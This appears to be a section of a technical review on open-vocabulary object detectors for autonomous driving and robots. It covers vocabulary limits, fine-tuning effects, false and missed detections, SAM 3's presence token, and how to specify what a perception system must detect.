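Running a detector without prompts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) explains that YOLOE's prompt-free mode still compares each object with a fixed vocabulary built into the model. This vocabulary is longer than a prompt list, and the operator can't see that it is there. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that the usual evaluation measures agreement with the user's vocabulary and doesn't test whether the model can discover anything else.

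### What narrow fine-tuning does to other objects

Fine-tuning can improve detection for names the detector handles poorly, as it did for gloves and hats, but it can also make the detector worse at finding or naming everything else. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors for narrow uses and then tested them on COCO objects outside the new vocabularies. For OWLv2, the new task had 22 classes of tabletop objects and 247 labelled images, 62 of them reserved for testing.

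The researchers measured coverage, the share of real objects that at least one of the detector's 300 highest-ranked boxes overlaps well enough:

$$C_\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{300}} \mathrm{IoU}(r,b) \ge \tau\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of real objects, $\mathcal{R}_{300}$ contains the detector's 300 boxes for the same image, and $\tau$ is the required IoU. The bracket is 1 if some box reaches this IoU with the object and 0 otherwise. The measure does not use labels, so it separates failures to locate an object from failures to name it.

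| OWLv2 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on the new task | 63.8 | 79.8 |
| AP on 21,861 objects outside its vocabulary | 55.6 | 7.2 |
| Coverage of those objects at an IoU of 0.5 | 98.0 | 78.0 |
| Coverage of those objects at an IoU of 0.7 | 90.1 | 37.8 |

The model still boxed more than three quarters of the outside objects at the looser IoU, but it could hardly name them any more. An engineer who later adds a prompt that worked with the original model may find it nearly useless. A test on only the 22 new classes would show the improvement but not this loss.

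Fine-tuned versions that do better on the new task can have worse coverage. When two fine-tuned versions of YOLOX, a closed-set detector, were compared, the more accurate one had higher coverage in only 12 to 21 per cent of comparisons. Much of YOLOX's coverage loss at an IoU of 0.5 occurred because boxes still among its candidates were ranked too low to reach later software. Its top 300 boxes lost 10.5 and 17.8 points of coverage on two tasks, but all 8,400 candidates together lost only 0.8 and 2.4.

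Two methods can limit the coverage lost in fine-tuning. When Bui and colleagues trained only two of OWLv2's vision layers, coverage at an IoU of 0.5 stayed at 97.7 per cent. This doesn't work for every detector. In three of the seven series of tests, a partly frozen model lost more coverage than a fully trained one. The other method sets each of the model's parameters to one quarter of its original value plus three quarters of its fine-tuned value. It recovered coverage in every case tested and lowered mAP on the new task by at most 2.5 points, but those cases were all closed-set detectors. COCO supplies a free test set for objects outside the vocabulary, so an engineer can run the same check before and after any fine-tuning.

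### Hazards outside the assigned task

A multimodal language model can describe things that nobody named, which might make it a useful partner for a detector, but a narrow instruction can remove much of this advantage. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested four language models on 36 written driving scenes, each describing a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When asked to report all hazards, the models mentioned the separate hazard almost every time. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, they mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. When told to report only that vehicle and mention nothing else, they still mentioned the hazard in 8 to 33 per cent.

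The lowest figures are unsurprising, since the models were following an explicit order. The middle condition is closer to how a developer might write an instruction, and it didn't forbid a warning. But the hazards were described in text, so the models didn't have to see them. Shin also ran a test with chest pictures that had a small star or disc pasted on. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, although it reported it in 96 per cent of cases when asked to describe everything.

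Shin tested seven models, all since replaced by newer ones, and their results differed widely. In written radiology cases with narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still mentioned a second, dangerous finding 83 to 96 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 never did in its valid answers. A developer therefore has to test the particular model and instruction together.

Shin also gave a second model an open instruction to look for dangerous findings that the first had left out. The second model recovered all 24 omitted findings and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with nothing to find. The check was tested only on written radiology cases, so whether it would work on a road is unknown. A prompted detector has no equivalent of the open instruction, because it can't report anything without a name. Its designer must get the same protection from a catch-all prompt, a longer list, or a method that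 works without names.

### Asking for "obstacle"

The simplest way to detect objects nobody named is to use a generic prompt. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) reports an early test of such prompts on RoadObstacle21, a set of images with bottles, stuffed toys, tree stumps and other objects on roads. Grounding DINO's AP was 48.3 with "foreground objects", 39.8 with "objects on road" and 15.2 with "unexpected objects on road". "Unexpected" describes how an object relates to its surroundings, so the detector has no appearance to match it with.

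Running two generic prompts separately and merging the boxes found 457 of the 557 obstacles (recall 0.82) but also produced 350 false boxes (precision 0.57), which would make a car brake unnecessarily far too often. OmDet-Turbo, another open-vocabulary detector, produced only 39 false boxes with the prompt "objects on road", but it found just half of the obstacles, so a car relying on it would fail to brake for the other half.

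Even these results benefited from knowledge of the test images, because Ilyas and colleagues tried prompts on each dataset and kept those that worked. For part of another set, in which the obstacles were people, they used "living beings". For a third set, with many farm animals, they combined "foreground big objects", "sheep" and "animals", but an engineer who expected sheep could already add "sheep" to the vocabulary.

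Generic words did much worse when the prompt also listed specific ones. Li and colleagues gave YOLO-World a list of known classes plus the word "object". It found 16.6 per cent of the unknown objects in a test based on everyday photographs, and 2.1 per cent in one based on nuScenes. In the nuScenes test the list initially named only vehicles, so the unknown objects included pedestrians. One possible reason is that "object" fits a car as well as a pedestrian, so it does not steer the model towards things missing from the list.

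### Longer vocabularies

Miller and colleagues found that adding more names to a short list didn't solve the problem. As the list grew, the models became less accurate on the original task and worse at dealing with objects outside the list.

*Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) reports a much better result for models that label pixels. The researchers added 150 names of other things to the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. With the longer list and no special training for unknown objects, the models beat specialized methods on road-anomaly benchmarks.

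The results are compatible, because a road-anomaly test only requires the model to decide whether a pixel belongs to something unusual. If the model calls a crate a suitcase, the answer still counts as correct, since neither is among the 19 street classes. Prompting with a list of likely debris can therefore flag unusual objects even if the model misnames many of them. The 150 names were also curated, and nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry.

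Extra names that the system never reports, like those that Zhang and colleagues added as context, can also prevent wrong labels. With such names added, the share of unlisted objects reported under a listed name fell from 52 to 10 per cent for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 24 per cent for LLMDet. This helps someone looking for bowls, because the vase disappears from the output. On a road, the object that disappears could be the ladder, so the software would have to keep its box and pass it on as an obstacle without a confirmed name.

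Adding names to the prompt can also change the results for names already in it. In the forest images, GLIP, an older detector with early fusion, had an AP of 48.6 for "person" when that was the only name in the prompt and 58.7 when Kim and colleagues added "gloves". Grounding DINO's AP for "person" varied between 55.2 and 58.7 depending on the other names in the prompt, while OWLv2's stayed at 58.0 regardless.

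A robot that works in one place could build the list from experience. *QueryAdapter* (2025) uses a captioning model to name the objects a robot has already seen, then treats the most common names as classes to reject when they don't match the operator's request. This fits the list to the building, but an object new to the building won't be on it.

### Learned classes for the unknown

Instead of writing more names, a developer can train the detector to recognize that something is missing from the list. *OOVDet* (2026) does this with a single extra class that covers everything the vocabulary leaves undefined. Li and colleagues' method constructs a vector for unknown objects from the vector for "object", $w_0$, and the average vector of the known classes, $\bar{w}$:

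$$w_U = w_0 - \alpha\frac{\bar{w}}{\lVert\bar{w}\rVert}$$

Subtracting the average moves the vector away from things the list already covers, and $\alpha$ sets how far. Suppose the known classes are all vehicles, whose average vector is (1, 0), and the vector for "object" is (0.6, 0.8). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new vector is (0.1, 0.8). Its cosine similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.12 for a vehicle at (1, 0) and rises from 0.8 to 0.99 for a pedestrian at (0, 1).

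This helps with far unknowns. For near ones, the method trains a small network for each known class to check whether a region belongs to that class. If a mobility scooter matches "motorcycle" but fails the motorcycle check, the method labels it "unknown".

The full method found 73.5 per cent of unknown objects in the test based on everyday photographs, but only 45.5 per cent in the nuScenes test, which uses driving scenes. On nuScenes, it also reduced the count of unknown objects reported under known names from 12,316 to 1,724. Either part of the method alone found less than 30 per cent of the unknown objects in that dataset. The comparison with YOLO-World favours the new method, because it learned from labelled images of the known classes and YOLO-World did not.

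Recall for unknown objects doesn't measure how often the system reports an object where there is none. Measuring that requires images in which people have labelled every object, including those that belong to no class. Most datasets lack such labels, so a correct box around an unlabelled crate can count as an error. For this reason, *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) added labels by hand to a set of COCO images.

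A planner can do little with the label "unknown" except avoid the object. Some methods therefore assign unfamiliar objects to a broader class, such as "animal" for a zebra. A planner could infer from "animal" that the object may move. *NEST* (2026) discusses these methods and presents a detector that finds unknown objects without prompts.

### Finding obstacles without names

Software can remove the lidar points that lie on the ground and treat the remaining clusters as obstacles. An occupancy method divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and uses lidar or cameras to estimate which ones contain something. Depth from stereo cameras can also be used to detect obstacles. None of these methods uses a vocabulary, so a forgotten or badly worded prompt cannot cause them to miss an object.

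Name-free methods miss objects for physical reasons rather than because of how the objects are named. Spot's depth map, for example, missed thin wires and glass doors. A prompted detector and a name-free method can therefore each catch some objects that the other misses, provided the planner acts on an obstacle that only one of them reports.

Researchers have also looked for unnamed obstacles in ordinary camera images. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses SAM 2, a predecessor of SAM 3 that takes points and boxes as prompts, to outline the road. It then combines the model's confidence with depth estimated from a single image to find objects that don't belong on the road. The method needs no training on driving scenes and no object names, but its prompt must still specify where the road is. A single point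 on the road gave very poor results, while three points on the road, two off it and a box worked far better.

Many recent camera methods use names in a supporting role. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods often raised false alarms for sky and vegetation and missed real obstacles. They reduce these false alarms by comparing the image with the names of known categories. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines an outline of the road with a check by CLIP. Its tests, like those in much of this research, count anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes as an unknown object. A model trained on web images has already learned many such objects, so these tests measure detection of objects that nobody named more than detection of objects that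 no model has learned.

Even a perfect obstacle map does not record what each obstacle is. Something a metre high at the edge of the road could be a bollard, a bag of leaves or a child. The car can avoid hitting any of them, but only the child might run into the road, so the car should slow down before that happens. Spot needs separate rules for ladders, wires and puddles for the same reason. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* adds that an animal, a tool and a piece of debris on the road can call for different decisions.

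A system can find an obstacle first and name it afterwards. *Identifying the Unknown* does this for a robot that works with objects on behalf of a person. One network flags anything unusual, and a second names it without a prompt from the operator. The method in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) also names the objects it flags, and it ranked sixth on one measure of a public road-anomaly leaderboard.

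With this order, the planner can start to avoid an object before any name arrives, so it can still avoid one that the detector fails to name. A wrong name can still do harm if it makes the planner less cautious, for example if the system labels a crouching child "plastic bag". A sensible design would let a name increase caution immediately but require much stronger evidence before letting a name reduce it. The designer should then use the hazards to decide which kinds of object need their own response.

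## Detections driven by expectation

Even when the prompt is clear and the object is familiar, a detector relies partly on what it learned in training about where things usually appear. Prompted with "pedestrian" at an empty zebra crossing, it may box a coat hung on a bollard. Prompted with "sofa" on a motorway, it may miss one lying in the lane because the sofas in its training images stood in living rooms. Researchers call this learned expectation a prior. It can come from the words of the prompt (a language prior) or from the surroundings in the image (a scene prior).

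### How training creates expectations

Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. A caption about a zebra crossing that doesn't mention pedestrians could belong to an empty crossing or a busy one, so developers can't treat every unmentioned thing as absent. Captions therefore give a model few reliable examples of an empty crossing that should score low for "pedestrian". The false pairs in CLIP's training don't fill this gap, because most of them are easy to reject. For example, a model learns very little about empty crossings from a photo of one paired with a caption about a birthday cake.

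How some models are trained makes this worse. Chang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whether, Not Just Where*, point out that models for finding objects in aerial images mostly train on queries that have an answer. Such a model learns to return a location every time. Kang and colleagues found that retraining a detector mainly on captions with negations made it better at rejecting absent objects, which supports the idea that training data is part of the cause.

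Models learn scene priors from which objects appear together in training images. Qu and Xie measured the effect of these priors on CLIP using whole images, so their results suggest but do not show that a detector trained on boxes would miss a sofa on a motorway for the same reason.

### When the prompt suggests the object

Kim and colleagues counted false "person" detections on 4,400 forest images that showed no people, though most showed belongings such as jackets and bags. At a threshold of 0.25, Grounding DINO drew 3,977 false boxes when "person" was the only name in the prompt. About 74 per cent of them lay on a belonging. Another 818 boxes touched no labelled object. The boxes on belongings could reflect a learned expectation that clothes have people in them, or the detector may have used "person" because the prompt contained no better name.

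Adding the names of five kinds of belongings to the prompt "person" reduced the false boxes to 1,467. After fine-tuning, the same six names produced 301, but "person" alone produced 5,172, more than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers had used all six names throughout the fine-tuning, so the improvement depended on the full prompt. A rescue team that shortened it to "person" would get 17 times as many false boxes.

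Adding names to the prompt doesn't help every detector. GLIP produced about 20 false detections of people per image with either prompt, mostly on the forest background. OWLv2 produced none, possibly because a threshold of 0.25 is high for its scores.

Detectors with early fusion may report absent objects because of how attention works. The attention weights over the prompt add up to 1, so an image region takes in information from the prompt even when none of the prompt's words describe it. An earlier study called Tractor-Dogs, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, traced such reports to this mixing of text and image. Its remedy was to add "attention sinks", meaningless extra tokens that can absorb some of the attention.

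Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to their test with eight COCO classes. With 24 sinks, the share of unlisted objects that Grounding DINO reported under a listed name fell from 52 to 25 per cent. Real names for the scene had lowered it further, to 10 per cent.

### When the surroundings suggest the object

Even in a late-fusion detector such as OWLv2, the image vectors can contain information about the surroundings, so a misleading scene can raise the score for a wrong name.

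Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Pixels to Concepts* with 2,146 edited photographs. In 593 of them, an image generator replaced the surroundings but left the object unchanged. For example, a skateboarder stood in snow, and the misleading prompt was "snowboarder". Other edits changed an object's surface, such as a suitcase with a giraffe pattern (prompt "giraffe"), or its material, such as a dove turned into crystal (prompt "living dove"). The table shows the percentage of misleading prompts that each system accepted.

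| System | Surface changed | Surroundings changed | Material changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 |
| OWLv2, with outlines from SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| SAM 3, checked by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 |

Grounded SAM 2, which joins a text-prompted detector to SAM 2, accepted nearly everything, so its 98.1 per cent isn't specific evidence of a scene prior. The results for YOLO-World and OWLv2 are more informative, because both were much more likely to accept a wrong name when the surroundings supported it than when the object's surface did. The comparison is still imperfect, because a skateboarder looks more like a snowboarder than a suitcase looks like a giraffe, and some of the errors might have occurred without any snow.

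The high error rates for changed materials matter wherever a machine must distinguish living things from copies of them. If SAM 3 detects a crystal dove when prompted with "living dove", adding "living" or "real" to a prompt is unlikely to exclude statues and mannequins.

GPT-5.5 reduced SAM 3's errors for surfaces and materials but increased them for surroundings. Perhaps the language model also associates snow with snowboarders, though the experiment can't confirm this.

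### Models that answer in words

Models that describe images or answer questions about them also report objects that aren't there, but their errors follow a different pattern. For *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues generated 800 images in which the thing asked about is absent or unreadable. In 200 of them, the scene or a person's posture implies an object that is missing. They asked each question in five tones, from neutral to coercive.

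Several of the nine models almost never reported the implied object, however forceful the question. Yet the same models often invented a time for an unreadable clock or words for blurred text. In *MissingBench-Verified*, by contrast, newer models often listed an object's essential part after researchers had edited it out. The difference may arise because a direct question draws attention to whether the object is there, while a request to list all the parts leads the model to complete a familiar set.

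A detector gets neither kind of request, so none of these rates can predict how often it would box a missing pedestrian.

### Missing what is out of place

Each edited photograph also came with a correct prompt, to test whether the models would reject the right name. Judging from Liang and colleagues' scores, SAM 3 and OWLv2 accepted the correct name in about 94 per cent of the images with changed surroundings, and YOLO-World in about 97 per cent. Unusual surroundings therefore led these models to accept a wrong name more often than to reject the right one. However, the objects were easy to see, since human reviewers had discarded images in which the object was unclear. Surroundings may influence a detector more when the object is small or half-hidden, because the image then shows less detail of the object itself.

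Results on road scenes are less reassuring. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) took 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small obstacles on streets, and used an image generator to replace the obstacles with strange objects. They made 20 different replacements for each photograph. For variety, they gave the generator up to four random nouns at a time and asked for a hybrid.

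With the prompt "object" and a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 14 per cent of the real obstacles and 16 per cent of the generated ones. With "something on the street", it missed 44 and 54 per cent. The misses were concentrated in certain photographs. When the researchers generated new objects using other generator settings, the number of misses per photograph correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between versions. The correlation with misses of the real obstacles was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.61.

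Every replacement stood in the same spot as the original obstacle, so either the scene or the spot could have caused the misses. The researchers therefore chose several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, placing a random object at a random spot on the road in each copy. The misses clustered in certain areas, including parts of scenes that had seemed easy, while Grounding DINO found nearly all the objects in some parts of scenes that had seemed hard. In a further test on images from nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes, the misses still clustered when the object was always a robot.

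Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's location affects detection more than what kind of object it is. The blind spots also moved when the scene, prompt or model changed, so an engineer can't map them once and then avoid them. Testing fifty kinds of debris at one point in the lane could miss a blind spot a few metres further on.

These results don't establish that an expectation caused the misses, because lighting, road texture and contrast also vary from place to place. The boxes for the randomly placed objects had the same size in pixels everywhere, so an object far up the road was unnaturally large. The prompts were also generic, and "object" has no typical surroundings as "sofa" does. A direct test would place the same sofa at the same apparent size and contrast in a living room and on a road, and prompt for it by name in both.

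### SAM 3's presence token

Carion and colleagues gave SAM 3 a separate component for deciding whether the named thing is in the image. They reasoned that this decision benefits from the whole scene, while an accurate outline depends on local detail. Using each candidate region for both tasks can make the outlines less accurate.

The component is called the presence token. It is a learned vector that passes through the decoder together with the vectors for the candidate regions. From its final value, the model computes one score between 0 and 1 for the whole image, which estimates the probability that the concept is present. Each candidate region $i$ gets its own score, which estimates the probability that the region matches the phrase if the concept is present. The model multiplies the two:

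$$s_i = P(\text{present}) \times P(i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

It then keeps the regions whose product is at least 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ladder lies in the lane ahead and the prompt is "ladder". The region around the ladder scores 0.95 and a stretch of fence scores 0.20. If the presence score is 0.90, the final scores are 0.86 and 0.18, and the system reports the ladder. If the presence score is 0.45, perhaps because ladders rarely lie on motorways, the final scores are 0.43 and 0.09, and the system reports nothing, although it has placed an almost perfect box around the ladder. No region's final score can exceed the presence score, so a presence score below 0.5 rules out a detection however good the box is.

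With a threshold of 0.4, the system would detect the ladder in this frame. In another frame with no ladder, the presence score might also be 0.45, and a fence might score 0.92 because it is the most ladder-like object in view. The product is 0.41, which is above the threshold, so the car would brake for the fence.

The fence can score this high because the developers trained the model's two scores differently. They trained the presence score on every image and phrase, with yes or no as the target. They trained the region scores only on images that contain the concept, so the model never has to learn how to score regions when the concept is absent. When the developers also trained the region scores on images without the concept, the combined score on the Gold test set fell from 54.0 to 52.2.

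### Hard negatives

Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are not in the image but that an earlier version of SAM 3 had returned an outline for anyway. For a picture of a mobility scooter, "motorcycle" could be one. Unlike a random false caption, such a phrase targets a mistake the model actually makes.

The developers measured the effect with the correlation used as the presence part of the Gold score. If half the phrases were present and the model was equally accurate on present and absent phrases, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that 72 per cent of its decisions were correct, and 0.68 would mean 84 per cent.

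| Hard negatives per image | Presence | Outlines (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The first five phrases per image brought most of the improvement, and the outlines hardly changed. This is good evidence that a lack of difficult examples of absent objects causes many false detections. The evidence comes from a detector, so it does not rely on inference from another kind of model.

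The presence token had a smaller effect in a separate experiment. The two experiments used different training runs, so their gains can't be added. The token raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the F1 for outlines from 65.4 to 63.4. The combined score still rose, from 50.7 to 52.2, because it also depends on correct rejections. But the F1 covers only images that contain the named thing, and those are the images in which a car could hit it. A developer who cares more about missed hazards than about false alarms might not accept a lower F1.

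### When the presence score hides a detection

*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* shows that the problem in the ladder example occurs with real images. In one test on COD10K, a collection of photographs that includes many camouflaged animals, SAM 3 returned a detection on only 2 per cent of the test images when given the prompt "camouflaged object". When the researchers set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the average overlap (IoU) between the model's output and the correct region rose from 0.010 to 0.469. The model had located many of the animals, but the presence score had suppressed those detections.

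Plain nouns avoid much of the problem, as they did with "glass". On typical tests with category names, SAM 3 returned a detection for 99 per cent of images that contained the object. But when the researchers prompted for camouflaged animals by their ordinary names, SAM 3 found nothing in a third of the images. Low region scores may explain some of these misses. A dark tyre on wet asphalt is also hard to tell from its background, so a plain noun may not be enough on a road, although the study didn't test road hazards.

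Removing the presence score doesn't solve the problem. Across seven tasks involving things like shadows, mirrors and camouflage, setting the score to 1 meant that SAM 3 returned something for 90.5 per cent of present concepts, up from 35.9 per cent, but correctly rejected only 22.4 per cent of absent ones, down from 99.6 per cent.

Training can make a model better both at responding to concepts that are present and at rejecting those that are absent. After fine-tuning on these tasks, SAM 3 responded to 98.2 per cent of the present concepts and rejected 86.7 per cent of the absent ones. An engineer could do the same for a short list of hazards, but would need, for each hazard, images that someone has checked do not contain it. Fine-tuning also lowered SAM 3's score on Gold from 53.9 to 48.7, mostly because the model became worse at deciding whether other things were present.

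### Testing and training with absent queries

An absent query names something that isn't in the image, so the detector should return nothing. Ma and colleagues list the benchmarks gRefCOCO and Ref-ZOM, which include such queries, and OmniLabel, which adds false descriptions to a detection test. They also cite GroundingME, on which most multimodal language models scored zero at rejecting such queries.

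Models that return a region for a written request do badly on queries for absent concepts unless their training included such queries. In the comparison with SAM 3, four released models that combine a language model with a component that outlines objects rejected between 2 and 14 per cent of the absent concepts, and a fifth rejected none.

Chang and colleagues took models that output bounding boxes as text and trained them to reject queries for objects absent from an aerial image. They started with labelled examples, such as an image with a box around a baseball diamond. A language model then wrote new queries for each image. Some reworded the original query and kept its box, while others named a clearly different object, such as a harbour, and had "absent" as the correct answer.

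Queries for something similar to the baseball diamond needed more care, because the image might contain it. For these, the researchers asked an existing model for a box several times. If the boxes agreed and lay away from the baseball diamond, the method treated them as a new object. If they agreed but lay on the diamond, it treated the queried object as absent. It discarded queries with scattered boxes, since failing to find an object doesn't prove it is absent.

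Before this training, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL rejected 0.05 per cent of queries for absent objects. Afterwards it rejected 97.81 per cent. Its accuracy on objects that were present also rose, from 62.48 to 66.30 per cent, so learning to reject didn't make this model miss more objects. However, the test used only clearly different categories, and rejecting "harbour" in a picture of a sports ground is easier than rejecting "pedestrian" when the picture shows a coat on a bollard. These models also don't produce the usual region scores, so applying the result to a detector such as Grounding DINO is also an extrapolation.

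Even correctly rejecting 97.81 per cent of queries for absent objects would be too low for a vehicle. Suppose a car checks 20 prompts on each of ten frames a second, and 18 of the named objects are absent from a typical frame. Of the 180 queries a second for absent objects, a detector that wrongly accepted 2.19 per cent would produce about four false detections every second. Many would be the same mistake repeated from frame to frame, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but waiting for a second frame to confirm a detection would also remove fewer of them.

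## Writing down what must be detected

Once a designer has decided which kinds of object need their own response, other people, such as the tester and the engineer who writes the planner, need to know exactly what each kind includes, for example whether a person on crutches or on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why nobody can settle such questions with a complete formal rule.

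ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for preventing hazards caused by malfunctions, assumes that developers can specify each piece of software completely and then check the software against the specification. For the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", developers would need a rule that decides, for every possible camera image, whether it shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a rule, and people themselves seem to learn categories like this partly from examples.

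### Defining a pedestrian by legs and torso

Engineers can write partial rules. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is that an object is very probably a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. But this rule doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, or a person whose head is behind a van. Another partial rule is that pedestrians are less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This excludes taller objects, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either.

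In formal logic, the description of the body looks roughly like this:

$$\exists\, l, l', a, a', t, h:\ \mathrm{Leg}(l) \wedge \mathrm{Leg}(l') \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a) \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a') \wedge \mathrm{Torso}(t) \wedge \mathrm{Head}(h)$$

The full version also requires the parts to be distinct and connected. A program that applies the formula must first identify which pixels show a leg, and nobody can specify "leg" in terms of pixels either. Defining a leg by its thigh, knee and foot leaves the same problem for each of those parts. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest a representation closer to the image, such as a jointed outline of a body that software fits to the pixels. People can inspect such an outline, although training examples still determine part of it.

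A set of training images can't replace the missing rule, because it contains a limited number of cases, while a specification applies to every image the car might record.

The lack of a specification also makes testing harder. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If a component has a specification but people can't interpret its inner workings, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply. Without a specification, only 52 per cent apply, even when people can interpret the component. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so their developers depend heavily on having a written specification to test against.

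### Whether a prompt supplies the definition

An open-vocabulary detector seems to avoid the grounding problem, because it takes the word "pedestrian" and returns boxes without any rule about legs.

There is a good argument that this is a solution. If people need examples to learn what a pedestrian is, then a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures has seen plenty, surely including people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by vans. Captions also reflect ordinary usage, which a requirement to give way to pedestrians relies on too. Salay and Czarnecki want a specification to cover a large or infinite set of cases, have an exact meaning, allow automatic queries, and let people understand its limits by examining it. A prompt with a fixed model and threshold does well on all but the last. It gives a definite answer for any image, and anyone can query it by running the detector.

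The argument against treating the prompt as the specification is that a specification must make it possible for the detector to be wrong. Suppose "pedestrian" means whatever the detector boxes when given that prompt. If it doesn't box a woman on crutches, she is not a pedestrian, and the detector has missed nothing. To count this as a miss, a tester needs a definition of "pedestrian" that doesn't come from the detector.

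A detector's training captions can't define exactly what a prompt word covers, because the people who wrote them never agreed on the word's limits and weren't thinking about cars. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from the nuImages dataset. The dataset's labelling rules treat a truck's cab and trailer as separate objects, but a detector prompted with "truck" boxed the whole vehicle. The rules also count a cyclist as part of the bicycle, but the detector's box didn't follow that rule. In both cases, the detector's box matched the normal English meaning of the word.

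Engineers can try several wordings of a prompt and keep the one that returns the right objects, but only if they already have a definition of those objects in mind. A tester can't use that definition until someone writes it down. A prompt solves much of the technical problem of connecting a word to pixels, but the training captions determine what the word covers. The vocabulary still acts as a specification in the running system, but it can't also be the standard for judging that system.

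### What to perceive and how well

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides the written requirement into a concept specification and a performance specification.

The concept specification states what the system must perceive. It first defines a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither a rider nor inside a vehicle. It then lists the information the planner needs about each pedestrian, such as position, size, movement and activity. It also lists variations that could make detection harder, including poor light, partial occlusion, different clothing and crowds.

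The performance specification states how well the system must perceive these things. It gives the required detection distance for each driving situation, limits on errors, and the time available. These figures come from the hazards. A car needs to detect slight roughness in the road only for comfort, so errors there matter little, but missing a large pothole can cause a crash. A vocabulary that contains both "rough road" and "pothole" therefore needs a separate performance specification for each prompt. These requirements can't go into the prompt, because a text encoder treats "pedestrian within 40 metres" as a longer phrase to compare with image regions and doesn't measure distance.

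Even a careful definition leaves gaps. A child on the kerb who is about to step out is not yet in the road, and it is unclear whether a mobility scooter counts as a vehicle. Czarnecki and Salay call this conceptual uncertainty. They suggest assessing it through expert review or by measuring how often labellers disagree. Labellers also disagree because an image is dark or someone makes a mistake, so the developer has to find the reason for a disagreement before rewriting the definition.

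A clearer definition improves a closed-set detector by making its training labels more consistent. A prompted detector is trained on existing captions whose writers never saw the definition, so clarifying the definition improves the tests but doesn't change the detector unless the developer also changes the prompt or fine-tunes the model.

Partial rules are useful in a concept specification even though they don't define the whole category. Some of them state what should happen when the image changes. If $F(I)$ is the system's answer for image $I$ and $g$ is a change that shouldn't matter, such as added snow, the rule is

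$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

Salay and Czarnecki call such a rule an invariant. It applies to every image, so a developer can check it on pictures that nobody has labelled. A prompted detector has the prompt $p$ as a second input, which suggests another invariant. For two equivalent prompts $p$ and $p'$,

$$F(I, p) = F(I, p')$$

Thakur and Singhal's benchmark measures how far detectors depart from this rule, and the departures are often large. If a developer includes the rule in the specification, with a stated tolerance, the detector can be tested for consistent results across different wordings of the prompt.

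### Categories from traffic law

A concept specification needs a list of categories, and developers often take that list from the dataset they use. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) instead derives one from German traffic law, grouping objects by what the law requires a driver to do about them.

The researchers first listed every duty in the regulations and the objects it concerns. For example, drivers must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing, so a car has a duty towards pedestrians and also needs to perceive the crossing. They grouped objects with exactly the same duties into one category, then arranged the categories in a tree, where each category has all the duties of the one above it and some more. When a category could have gone under several others, they chose one by comparing the penalties for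 breaking the duties.

Next, they split categories whose members differed in how likely a collision was or how much harm it would do. They separated road users with little protection from those in vehicles, and obstacles that would probably injure someone from those that would not. They also considered that children and animals can move unpredictably.

A driver has the same duties towards a tree and a wall, but the two look so different that a single category for both would be hard to label and detect. In the last step, the researchers therefore added recognizable kinds of object named in the law or in driving datasets.

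| Basis | Categories added |
|---|---|
| Duties in the law | 39 |
| Harm and likelihood of collision | 6 |
| Appearance, named in the law | 55 |
| Appearance, from detection datasets | 5 |
| Appearance, from datasets that label pixels | 20 |

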